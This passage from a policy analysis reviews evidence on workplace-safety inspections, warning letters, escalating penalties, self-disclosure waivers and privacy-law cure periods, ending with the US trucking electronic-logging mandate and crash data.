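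In fixed workplaces such as factories, schools and farms, claim rates fell about as much after advice as after enforcement. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) reports that, averaged over five years, claim rates fell by 21.3 percent in the year after a consultation, by 21.8 percent in the year after an inspection, and by 1.2 percent at firms that received neither. In industries where the worksite moves, such as construction and trucking, claim rates rose by 13.8 percent after consultations, but fell by 6.8 percent after inspections and by 3.1 percent at firms that had no visit.

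The figures for moving worksites rest on very few firms, with only 42 consultations meeting the criteria in the latest year. If, hypothetically, 42 firms had 20 workers each and 3 in every 100 workers made a claim in a year, there would be about 25 claims, and chance alone would often move that total by five, or 20 percent, in either direction. Averaging over five years makes the result more stable, but it remains uncertain. Foley attributes most of the poor record of these consultations since 2011 to two years, 2017 and 2021. The rise of 13.8 percent is therefore poor evidence that advice harms builders, though nothing in the series suggests that it helps them much.

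The selection effect applies to both kinds of workplace, because firms usually request consultations themselves. If mostly careful owners request them, the fixed-site figure overstates the benefit of the advice. But a builder might ask for advice because a more dangerous job is about to start, and claims would then rise whatever the adviser did.

Inspectors choose many sites for their bad records, so part of the fall in claim rates after inspections would probably have happened anyway. The Institute for Work & Health, a research institute in Toronto, raised this objection to the Washington method in a 2012 briefing, *The effectiveness of targeted labour inspections in occupational health and safety*. It noted that the comparison firms had average claim rates, and that statistical adjustment may not fully remove the natural fall among firms that began with high ones. If so, the true effect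 of inspections is smaller than 21.8 percent, and the near-tie with consultations is less meaningful than it seems.

Foley also reports the figures without strains and other musculoskeletal disorders, whose causes no specific state rule covers. The five-year fall after inspections in fixed workplaces is then almost unchanged, at 20.8 percent, but the fall after consultations shrinks to 10.7 percent. One explanation is that an adviser can talk about lifting and posture as readily as about machine guards, while an inspector concentrates on what the rules forbid. If so, advice has an advantage where no specific rule applies, but does only about half as well as inspection where one does. There were too few consultations to be confident of this, but the weaker result would apply to new rules, which make the law specific in the areas they cover.

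### Why a trial in Ontario found nothing

*A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) randomly assigned 2,153 manufacturing firms in Ontario to consultation, inspection or neither. The third group made it possible to test whether either programme worked, as well as to compare the two. The firms had poor safety records, but the trial excluded the very worst because the province was already sending inspectors to them four times a year. Over the next 21 months, injury claims fell by about 10 to 12 percent in all three groups, so neither consultation nor inspection made a detectable difference.

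In California, researchers found the opposite for inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety inspectorate picked some firms at random from the most dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of these firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make injuries seem to rise. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. There was some evidence that the gains lasted at least five years, and no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

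The most likely reason for the difference is that Ontario had very many inspectors. The province carried out 15 inspections a year for every 1,000 workers, against 0.5 in California. According to the Institute for Work & Health, 22 percent of Ontario's control firms received an inspection in the trial year anyway, and about 35 percent of firms in every group had received an inspection or investigation the year before. Meanwhile inspectors reached only 75 percent of the firms assigned to them. If an inspection in Ontario was exactly as effective as one in California, the expected gap between the groups was

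(0.75 − 0.22) × 9.4% ≈ 5%

which is about half the Californian effect and correspondingly harder to distinguish from chance. Recent visits may also have prompted the easiest improvements before the trial began, which would shrink the gap further.

How the firms were chosen probably matters too. Ontario selected individual firms with bad records, while California selected dangerous industries and then picked firms within them at random. Some of Ontario's firms had only had a run of bad luck, which would explain why the control group also improved. It also means that the programme directed part of its effort at firms with nothing unusual to fix.

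None of this shows that the consultations reduced injuries. Advisers from the province's health and safety associations contacted 83 percent of the firms assigned to them, but only 63 percent took up the help, even though the agency had chosen the firms for their poor records. Inspections of the control firms may have hidden a benefit from consultation too, so the trial does not prove that advice is useless. But it is the one randomised comparison of consultation and inspection that counted injuries, and it does not support the Washington figures for either.

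### How large the effect of an inspection is

A much larger test came later from OSHA, which used a lottery from 2001 to 2010 to decide which of the most hazardous US workplaces outside construction to inspect. Among 13,251 workplaces, being selected cut injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research. Actually being inspected cut them by 4 percent. Neither reduction was quite statistically significant.

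These figures are probably too low, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Most of the difference is probably due to the longer period and the adjustment for those later inspections. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson and his colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good.

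It is less certain how long the effect lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used a different feature of the same programme. OSHA targeted workplaces whose injury rate was above a cutoff, so workplaces just above it received many more inspections than near-identical ones just below. Inspections reduced the rate of cases that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer, but only in the following year. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services, which fits the Norwegian result.

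*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve studies of injuries and found a relative risk of 0.75, meaning inspected workplaces had 25 percent fewer injuries than uninspected ones. The margin of error is 3 to 43 percent fewer. Five studies of safety violations gave a relative risk of 0.68, just short of statistical significance.

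The studies behind the average disagree widely. The researchers estimate that about 99 percent of the variation among the injury studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The studies range from coal mines in the 1970s to truck companies in the 1990s, and they define inspections and injuries differently. Most are observational, so selection can distort them in the ways that Levine described to Congress. The two most recent studies on their own give a relative risk of 0.89. The Californian result was 9.4 percent and the federal one was between 3 and 9 percent, so a regulator should probably expect an inspection to prevent less than a tenth of injuries, not a quarter. That is still more than any randomised study has shown for advice alone.

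### The visit, the order and the fine

If inspections work mainly by teaching, a regulator could keep the visits during a guidance-first phase and drop the fines. Washington's data suggest that this would preserve part of the benefit. In fixed workplaces, claims fell by 15.5 percent after inspections that ended without a citation and by 24.7 percent after inspections that ended with one. But inspectors cite sites where they find problems, and those sites have more room to improve, so the citation cannot explain the whole gap. Given the Toronto institute's objection, the visit cannot explain the whole 15.5 percent fall either.

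Reviews of the wider literature tend to favour penalties. Cottrill (2016), in *Inspections with penalties help reduce workplace injuries*, reported on a review by the same institute, which concluded that inspections that can lead to orders and penalties motivate employers to improve safety. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not, which conflicts with Scholz's observation that larger OSHA penalties bring little extra improvement. Another US study reviewed by Schubert and colleagues found that states with more inspections and consultations had fewer deaths at work, while states with higher average penalties did not. The evidence that penalties matter is therefore stronger than the evidence on how large they should be.

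The same review offers some support for combining advice with enforcement. In the US study of deaths, inspections combined with consultation visits seemed more effective than inspections alone. In two other studies, workplaces were more likely to adopt safety measures when managers had a consultation session after an inspection. This order is the reverse of a guidance-first phase, and it may work better because managers listen more closely to an adviser after receiving a list of violations.

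Small firms may need the second step most. Schubert and colleagues describe research in which repeat violations became more frequent after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees and less frequent at firms with 250 or more. Large firms have safety staff who can turn an order into a routine, while a small firm may fix the cited machine and later break the same rule again. The pattern could also arise if inspectors return to small firms only when something has gone wrong.

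During a penalty-free period for a new rule, any deterrence has to come from the expectation of future enforcement. Researchers know much less about this than about the effect of a visit. A 2007 review by the Toronto institute found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries at the firms that receive them, but only limited evidence that they improve safety at other firms. The Californian design could not measure that wider effect. One clue is Matthew Johnson's earlier finding that publicising OSHA's penalties in press releases strengthened deterrence without any change in the chance of an inspection. The lead-paint letters offer another, although EPA had no extra inspectors to back them up. Short and colleagues warn that the letters' effect may wear off once contractors learn that an inspection is still unlikely, and their four months of data are too short to show how quickly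 that happens.

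## Warnings, cure periods and escalating penalties

With escalating penalties and cure periods, the enforcement a firm can expect depends on its record. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) describes this approach at Norway's pollution authority. The authority sent violators a letter describing the violation and the possible sanctions, and except in very severe cases it prosecuted only those that still did not comply. The letter seemed to be enough for most firms, and the authority hardly ever imposed a severe sanction. But if firms can count on a second chance, it is not clear why any of them would comply before the letter arrives.

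### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known argument for starting mildly comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator should expect to use it. An inspector starts at the base with nearly every firm, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and moves back down once it does.

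This gets around the problem that regulators can't tell an ignorant firm from a calculating one. A firm that only needed an explanation will comply once it has one, with little effort from the regulator, while a calculating firm will ignore the advice and be penalized. Ayres and Braithwaite took much of this logic from Scholz, whose *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) treats regulator and firm as players in a repeated game. Each does better by cooperating, as long as the other expects retaliation for cheating.

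A warning also makes it implausible for a company to claim later that it misread the rule. Connecticut law gives companies sixty days to tell customers about a data breach, and in 2024 the state's attorney general sent dozens of warning letters to companies that had taken longer. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), a company that is late again after such a letter may face higher penalties, because the office can treat the new violation as wilful.

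If inspectors visit one firm in fifty each year, chosen at random, a firm will wait an average of fifty years for its warning and another fifty for its fine. Escalation therefore depends on inspectors returning sooner to firms they have already caught.

### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington worked out how much a regulator can gain by basing inspections and fines on a firm's past compliance. He wanted to explain why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, although the EPA rarely inspected them and seldom fined the violators it found. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) gives a general version of his model, in which the regulator sorts firms into an ordinary group and a target group. In the simplest case, a violator in the ordinary group pays no fine but moves to the target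 group, where inspections are more frequent and violators are fined. If inspectors find a firm in the target group complying, it has some chance of returning to the ordinary group.

Suppose compliance costs a firm 100 per period and the firm's discount factor is 0.95, so a cost of 100 next period weighs the same as 95 now. The chance of an inspection is 0.1 per period in the ordinary group and 0.5 in the target group. After a clean inspection, a firm in the target group returns to the ordinary group with probability 0.5.

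Consider a firm that violates in the ordinary group and complies in the target group. Let O be its total expected future cost, after discounting, when it is in the ordinary group, and T the same when it is in the target group. Then

O = 0.95 × (0.9 × O + 0.1 × T)

T = 100 + 0.95 × (0.25 × O + 0.75 × T)

In the ordinary group the firm pays nothing now and has a 0.1 chance of moving to the target group. In the target group it pays 100 and has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of returning to the ordinary group. The first equation gives O = 0.655 × T, and substituting this into the second gives T ≈ 758 and O ≈ 497.

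The firm could instead violate in the target group too. It would then never get out, and it would pay an expected fine of 0.5 × F every period, where F is the fine. Over an unlimited future, that adds up to

0.5 × F ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 10 × F

The firm complies in the target group if 758 is no more than 10 × F, so a fine of about 76 is enough. Without groups, a regulator that inspected every firm at the same rate of 0.5 would need a fine of 200, because 0.5 × F would have to reach 100. The fine can be lower with groups because the firm also has an incentive to comply from the chance of moving to the ordinary group, where it can save 100 a period.

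A firm in the ordinary group still violates. Complying all the time would cost it 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000, while violating until an inspector catches it would cost 497. The threat of being moved to the target group does not change this, because a firm willing to comply there pays at most 100 a period, the same as complying in the ordinary group would cost. A firm spends on average ten periods in the ordinary group and then four in the target group, so it complies in 4 of every 14 periods, or about 29 percent.

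The regulator can adjust the scheme, but it gives something up each time:

| Scheme | Fine needed in the target group | Share of periods in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 76 | 29% |
| Certain return after a clean inspection | 47 | 17% |
| Inspection chance of 0.2 in the ordinary group | 101 | 44% |
| No return to the ordinary group | 200 | 100% once caught |

If firms can return to the ordinary group more easily, a smaller fine is enough to make them comply in the stricter group, but they spend less time there, and it is the only group where they comply. More inspections in the ordinary group catch firms sooner, but they also make leaving the stricter group less valuable, so the fine has to rise.

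A free first stage therefore gives the regulator leverage only over firms it has already caught. Friesen's own proposal shows this, since she would stop inspecting the ordinary group and move firms into the target group by lottery. If the lottery picked one firm in ten each period, firms in the example would behave exactly as before, and the regulator would save a third of its inspections. Friesen also proves that targeting has no advantage for a regulator that wants full compliance. The expected fine in the ordinary group must then cover the whole cost of complying, which at an inspection chance of 0.1 means a fine of 1,000 for a first violation.

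So the model explains only half of Harrington's puzzle. In the example, the regulator never collects a fine because firms violate only where they face no fine, which matches the rarity of fines he observed. But firms in the example comply less than a third of the time, while he believed real firms complied most of the time. Some real firms presumably comply for reasons other than fines. Heyes and Rickman suggest another possibility in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), that EPA tolerated violations in some places in exchange for better compliance in others.

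In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups like Harrington's. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the researchers attribute to limits on people's reasoning. A regulator that set its fine at 76 should expect some firms to violate anyway, and perhaps some firms in the ordinary group to comply even when complying costs more than violating.

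### Warnings for honest mistakes

In Harrington's model, firms choose whether to violate. Nyborg and Telle also consider accidental violations and find a better reason for warnings.

In their model, prosecution costs money and the regulator's budget is fixed, so the more violators there are, the less the regulator can spend pursuing each one and the smaller the penalties it wins. Widespread compliance can sustain itself because a lone violator faces the full penalty, which is larger than the cost of complying. Widespread violation can also sustain itself, because each penalty is then smaller than that cost.

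Nyborg and Telle suggest an example with 1,000 firms, a compliance cost of $20,000 per firm, and a penalty of $2 for every dollar the regulator spends on a case. The regulator must then spend $10,000 per violator to make compliance worthwhile. With a budget of $200,000, it can deter firms as long as no more than 20 violate at once. If 21 do, the penalty falls below $20,000, and firms that expect the same penalty next time will all stop complying. Each would then face a penalty of only $400, and the regulator would need $10 million, at least for a while, to regain control.

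Accidents can push the firms over that edge even if none of them means to violate. If each firm has a 1.5 percent chance of violating by accident in a given period, about 15 will do so on average, but the number will exceed 20 in roughly one period in twelve. If the regulator warns violators first and prosecutes only those that do not correct the problem, nearly all of the accidental violators will correct it, and the regulator will usually have nobody to prosecute. It can then spend its budget on any firm that violates on purpose, so the threat of prosecution remains credible.

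The argument depends on the regulator noticing violations quickly. Nyborg and Telle assume that it checks every firm in every period, so a firm gains little by waiting for its warning. They acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main difficulty. Where inspections are rare, a firm can save money for years by not complying before anyone warns it, so warnings have the same weakness as the free stage in Harrington's model. The case for warnings is strongest for a new rule that many firms will break by mistake and whose violations are easy to see.

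### Fines and formal warnings at paper mills

The best test of whether mild responses work without fines comes from American pulp and paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large mills under 23 state and federal authorities between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited. An earlier version, *The Impact of Fines, Enforcement Actions, and Inspections on Environmental Compliance*, counted 423 violations, which led to only 24 fines and 44 milder formal actions, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance.

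In the year after an authority fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the state. Almost all of this effect came from the authority's reputation, as other mills reacted nearly as strongly as the fined mill. The reputation effect was still about 27 percent in the second year. The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by only 0.11 percent, which fits Scholz's observation about OSHA penalties.

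The milder actions had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on others, but there were only 44 of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect. They may also have been weak because no penalty followed. Eighteen authorities took milder formal actions over these pollutants, but only eight imposed any fine, so in at least ten jurisdictions a mill that received an order had no recent local fine to worry about. The researchers did not test whether orders work better in jurisdictions that also impose fines. Still, the result suggests that letters and orders alone are not enough for large plants that already know their limits. The lead-paint letters to Californian contractors did better, but they went mostly to small firms and asked only for an online form.

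A two-thirds reduction in violations from a single fine is surprisingly large, and the estimate is based on 24 fines. A state might issue a fine during a general crackdown, which would reduce violations in other ways too. Mills might also report less honestly once they fear a fine. Shimshack and Ward checked for misreporting by comparing reports made with and without an inspector present in the year after a fine, and found no difference.

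If fines work mainly by reputation, it matters which firms the regulator fines, and later work by the same researchers challenges the usual practice of escalating penalties. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, start from the fact that imposing a penalty takes staff time, negotiation and political capital. If each penalty costs the agency $5,000, penalizing every violation costs an average of $500 a year for a plant that violates once in ten years and $10,000 a year for one that violates twice a year.

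In Shimshack and Ward's data on large industrial water polluters, frequent violators responded more strongly to a given increase in the threat of enforcement, but raising that threat cost so much more for them that an extra dollar of enforcement prevented about ten times as many violations when aimed at infrequent violators. Harrington's model leads to the opposite advice because, in Friesen's version at least, fining costs the agency nothing. Shimshack and Ward do not claim that their numbers apply to other rules, and the plants they studied report their own violations, so the agency did not have to pay to find them. Still, a regulator that waives every first penalty may be giving up its cheapest deterrent.

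### Waiving fines for firms that report themselves

Another form of second chance requires the firm to come forward. In 1995 EPA adopted its Audit Policy, which reduced or waived penalties for firms that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) lists nine conditions for a full waiver. Among other things, the firm had to find the violation through an audit or a similar routine, disclose it within 21 days and before EPA announced an inspection, correct it within 60 days in most cases, and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm and repeat violations at the same site within three years.

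Even with a full waiver, the firm owed whatever it had saved by violating. Without this condition, a firm could skip its tests for a year, confess and keep the savings. Warnings and cure periods often lack such a condition, so a firm can delay compliance until someone notices and keep what it saved.

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, shows why such a policy mostly draws out violations that are cheap to admit. A firm that finds a violation gains from disclosing it only if

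R < s × F

where s is the chance that an inspector would find the violation, F is the full penalty, and R is the reduced penalty. Both F and R include the cost of putting things right. If s is one in twenty and F is $40,000, a firm will disclose only if disclosure costs it less than $2,000. A missing form passes that test, but a new treatment system doesn't. The policy also lowers the price of violating, so without more inspections or higher fines it cannot lead more firms to comply in the first place. It can only lead more of them to look for problems and fix them.

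About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations under EPA's self-disclosure policy in 2005, when the agency regulated 1.1 million facilities and inspected or evaluated 21,000 of them. Among disclosures between 2001 and 2005 for which EPA had penalty data, 97 percent received a complete waiver. An analysis of the policy's early years found that most of the disclosed violations were reporting or record-keeping failures.

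In *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, the sociologist Paul Stretesky compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that EPA had caught. After he adjusted for other differences, the odds that a case came from disclosure were almost fourteen times higher if it involved the law on reporting toxic chemicals, and larger companies were much more likely to disclose. Letters explaining the audit policy seemed to make more difference to small companies than to large ones, perhaps because large companies already had lawyers who knew about it. Recent inspections and enforcement did not predict disclosure. But every company in the comparison group had been caught, so the study can't show whether inspections push firms to confess instead of staying silent.

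Stafford studied about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001 and found no significant overall effect of the federal self-disclosure policy on compliance. In states with their own self-disclosure policies, she estimated that a typical facility was 4 percentage points less likely to be in violation, from a baseline of 21 percent, but also 10 points less likely to be inspected. States chose whether to adopt these policies, so selection could account for some of the difference.

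Leniency may also do harm that such figures miss. Stafford's later paper adds self-disclosure to Harrington's model and assumes that firms which confess get lighter inspection afterwards. In the model, firms then report more of their accidental violations, but under plausible conditions they also commit more deliberate ones, because a few small confessions reduce scrutiny of everything else. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about corporate crime, finding that where deterrence is already weak, discounts for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. Both results are theoretical, and Stafford's data did not show firms complying less overall under the federal policy.

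### Cure periods in privacy law

US states have recently included cure periods in their consumer privacy laws, and some AI laws have copied the idea. California's Consumer Privacy Act gave a company 30 days after notice to fix a violation. After that, the attorney general could seek up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. The first notices went out on July 1, 2020, the day enforcement began, according to IAPP's *Top 10 takeaways from the California AG's CCPA enforcement case examples*. They went to data brokers, marketing companies, media outlets and online retailers, among others.

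A year later Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the companies that had received a notice had complied within the 30 days. Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement* (2021) reported that the other 25 percent were cases still open, so 75 percent was not a final success rate. The figure also excludes companies that never received a notice.

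Bonta's office published 27 examples with the steps each company had taken, and cautioned that they left out some of the facts, according to Cooley's *Takeaways from the California Attorney General's First-Year CCPA Enforcement Update*. In every example, the office sought no penalty and said the company had cured the violation. The first public enforcement action, a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, came in August 2022, according to *Lessons Learned 3 Years After First CCPA Enforcement Action* (Andres, 2025). Until then, companies had gone more than two years without a public example of what happened to a firm that failed to cure. The right to cure ended in January 2023.

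From July 2023 until the end of 2024, Connecticut gave companies 60 days to fix violations of its privacy law. The attorney general's office searched companies' privacy notices for missing or misleading information and, by July 2025, had sent more than two dozen cure notices in four rounds. Nearly all the companies responded promptly. They listed the rights that the law gives consumers, added links for opting out of targeted advertising, enlarged the type, and deleted sentences implying that they would charge for requests.

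In November 2023, the Connecticut Attorney General sent the ticket seller TicketNetwork a cure notice because its privacy notice was largely unreadable and some of its tools for consumer requests did not work. According to the office's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025), the company repeatedly said it had fixed the problems when it had not. Twenty months after the cure notice, the company settled, paying $85,000 and agreeing to report on the requests it receives from consumers. The office could check the company's claims because anyone can read a privacy notice and try its links.

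Outsiders can check a company's privacy notice much more easily than whether it deletes a customer's data on request, and the cures Connecticut described were mostly changes to text and links. Some of those changes matter in practice, since a working opt-out link lets people use their right to opt out. But the attorney general also reported in April 2025 that many complaints still came from residents who had tried and failed to exercise their rights. A cure rate measures what the regulator asked for and was able to check, which in privacy law is mostly the notice.

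Cure notices also seem to have had little effect on companies that didn't receive one. Well over a year after the law took effect, the office was still finding privacy notices that companies had not updated for years. Harrington's model predicts this, because companies faced no penalty for complying late and had little chance of receiving a notice. Connecticut has since dropped the automatic 60-day cure period, and its office now issues notices of violation without one.

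## The penalty-free start and the date it ends

A penalty-free period, unlike a cure period, ends for every firm on the same date, and firms that know the date in advance can plan around it. American trucking offers the clearest evidence of how firms respond, because regulators tightened a new rule in two steps and inspectors checked millions of drivers before, between and after the steps.

US law has limited truckers' working hours since 1938. A driver may now drive for eleven hours within a fourteen-hour window and must then take ten hours off. Most drivers earn by the mile, so the limit reduces their income, and for decades they could get around it by writing false hours in a paper logbook. An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records when the vehicle moves, which makes lying much harder. Congress ordered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA),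 the federal truck regulator, to require the devices. FMCSA (2015) gave trucking companies (carriers) two years' notice, until December 18, 2017. Carriers already using an older type of automatic recorder could keep it for another two years.

The agency forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, but most of the benefit it estimated was saved paperwork, worth $2.4 billion of a total of about $3.0 billion a year. Safety made up less than $0.6 billion, and the costs were $1.8 billion. The limits on hours stayed the same, and Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* notes that complaints about the devices therefore suggest some operators had routinely been breaking the limits.

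### Fifteen weeks of light enforcement

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which coordinates roadside inspections, said in a statement that from December 18 inspectors would record every missing device and each state would decide whether to issue a citation. From April 1, 2018, inspectors would also order drivers without a device off the road. The alliance wanted to give carriers, their customers and inspectors time to adjust before those orders began.

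In November FMCSA softened the start further. Lockridge (2017), in *ELD Violations Won't Count Against CSA Scores During Transition Period*, reported that citations for a missing device would not affect a carrier's federal safety score until April. A bad score can raise a carrier's insurance premiums and drive away customers.

States could still fine drivers during this period, so it was not quite penalty-free. Lane Kidd, who ran an industry group that favoured the devices, told Lockridge that the fines would probably cost a driver more than the device. Regulators had suspended the two heaviest consequences but left this lighter one in place, so carriers may have complied more during these weeks than they would have with no threat of a fine.

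The inspectors needed the time as much as the carriers did. At a meeting a month before the deadline, Florida's chief of commercial vehicle enforcement asked the state officers in the room to raise a hand if they were ready, and nobody did. The software for reading the devices at the roadside was still in final testing.

### What carriers did with two years' notice

Most small carriers were late to adopt devices. CarrierLists, a data firm, surveyed small fleets through the autumn of 2017. By mid-September, 21 months after the agency issued the rule, only 15 percent of carriers with 5 to 99 trucks had begun adopting devices, according to Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a freight broker's summary of later research. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Survey* (2017) puts the share for fleets of up to 100 trucks at 23 percent in early October, 40 percent on November 3 and 75 percent in early December.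 The figures are self-reported, and the November one includes some fleets that had only started installing, so the true share with working devices was probably lower, but the rise is too steep for that to matter much.

Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman (2020), in *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*, used the same surveys to study 3,910 carriers between September and December. Larger carriers were more likely to comply early, but size made less difference as the deadline approached. Many of the smaller carriers, then, could have complied earlier but waited. Others faced obstacles such as a lack of capital, or held mistaken beliefs. Some thought the devices would alert the police whenever a driver exceeded the hours limit. FMCSA had estimated the average cost at $495 a truck per year, yet many carriers expected the expense to put them out of business.

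Some hoped the date would move. A bill in the House of Representatives would have postponed the rule by two years, and a separate amendment would have blocked money for enforcing it. Overdrive's *House rejects ELD delay provision* reported that the House rejected the amendment 246 to 173 on September 6. Transport Topics' *House Rejects Bid to Delay Dec. 18 ELD Mandate* reported that 67 Republicans voted against delay. Talk of postponement continued. Six weeks before the deadline, an industry expert told DC Velocity that 30 to 40 percent of drivers had not complied. When asked why, he mentioned media reports of possible delays. In a November poll by the trucking magazine Overdrive, about a third of readers had made no preparations and were unsure of their plans, and some intended to hold off and accept the consequences.

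None of this shows how much of the waiting came from hope of a postponement. Adoption rose sharply after the House vote, as one would expect if the vote had ended that hope, but it would have risen sharply anyway as December got closer.

The rush caused a shortage. One fleet had fitted recorders in half its trucks but had spent six months trying to equip the rest, because its supplier was overwhelmed with orders. Carriers that could have bought recorders in 2016 were competing for installers in November 2017.

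### Violations fell in two steps

Once the rule applied, most drivers had a device well before the harsher penalties began. Between the start of 2018 and March 20, inspectors found a driver without one in 32,819 of 796,827 inspections, or 4.1 percent, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The figure of nearly 13 percent for trucks in the newspaper's opening line is missing devices as a share of all violations, not of inspections. From April 2018 to July 2019, the rate was below 1 percent of inspections, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices* (2019).

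Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the separate question of whether drivers then kept to their hours, using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these early adopters as a comparison group for changes in smaller carriers' records.

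Across all carriers, inspectors found violations of the hours rules in 6 percent of inspections before the mandate and 3.8 percent during light enforcement. For the strict period that followed, Supply Chain Dive reported 2.5 percent and Overdrive's *Study* reported 2.9 percent. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own article in MH&L News, describes the total fall as more than 50 percent, which is consistent with either figure.

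Most of the improvement came from the smallest firms. Independent owner-operators, who typically run a single truck, had an intentional violation in 10.6 percent of inspections before the mandate, 8.0 percent during light enforcement and 6.0 percent after strict enforcement began. More than half of their improvement came before strict enforcement. At large carriers the rate fell only from 0.85 to 0.75 percent. The owner-operators' rate then levelled off at 5 or 6 percent, and Scott and his co-authors suspect that inspections were too rare to push it lower.

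The study can't show that light enforcement delivered most of the benefit and strict enforcement the rest, because every carrier went through the same two steps on the same dates. None faced strict enforcement from December 18. If they had, violations might have dropped to 6 percent at once. Or inspectors who weren't ready might have ordered the wrong drivers off the road, and suppliers with full order books might have been unable to serve honest carriers in time. The comparison group makes it possible to estimate the effect of the mandate, but not the effect of starting gently.

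The improvement lasted. On the agency's narrower measure, which covers only the daily and weekly limits, the share of inspections with a violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to about 0.5 percent in 2019. The improvement was easy to sustain because the device stays in the cab and keeps recording whether or not the carrier has learned to plan its routes better.

Two findings make the violation figures less impressive. According to Spot's summary, inspectors may have looked less closely at drivers with a working device. Joe DeLorenzo, FMCSA's chief enforcement officer, said in 2019 that false-log violations had not fallen along with the others, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. He thought many drivers were misapplying the rule. The device detects when the truck is moving, but drivers still enter what they are doing while it is stopped.

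A later study by Miller et al. followed inspections up to 2023 and found that, as enforcement tightened, violations fell further at carriers that used subcontracted drivers, particularly the larger ones. Carriers with many subcontractors may have had the most room to improve, and the large ones may have had more to lose from a damaged safety record.

### Crashes did not fall

Crashes are the outcome measure here, and by that measure the mandate did not deliver what FMCSA had forecast. There were 1,717 truck crashes a week on average before it, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 during strict enforcement. The middle figure should not be blamed on leniency, since the light period ran from mid-December to the end of March and the first average covers almost a full year. Overdrive also broke the numbers down by size of carrier:

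| Trucks operated | Crashes a week before the mandate | Crashes a week under strict enforcement | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operators | 154 | 160 | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly in the three smallest groups and fell slightly in the three largest, the reverse of what one would expect if better compliance with the hours rules prevented crashes. Comparing the same months of 2017 and 2018 removes seasonal effects and widens the gap. In that comparison, crashes rose by 11.6 percent for owner-operators and 9 percent for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas's *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. Large carriers had a slight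 drop that could be due to chance.

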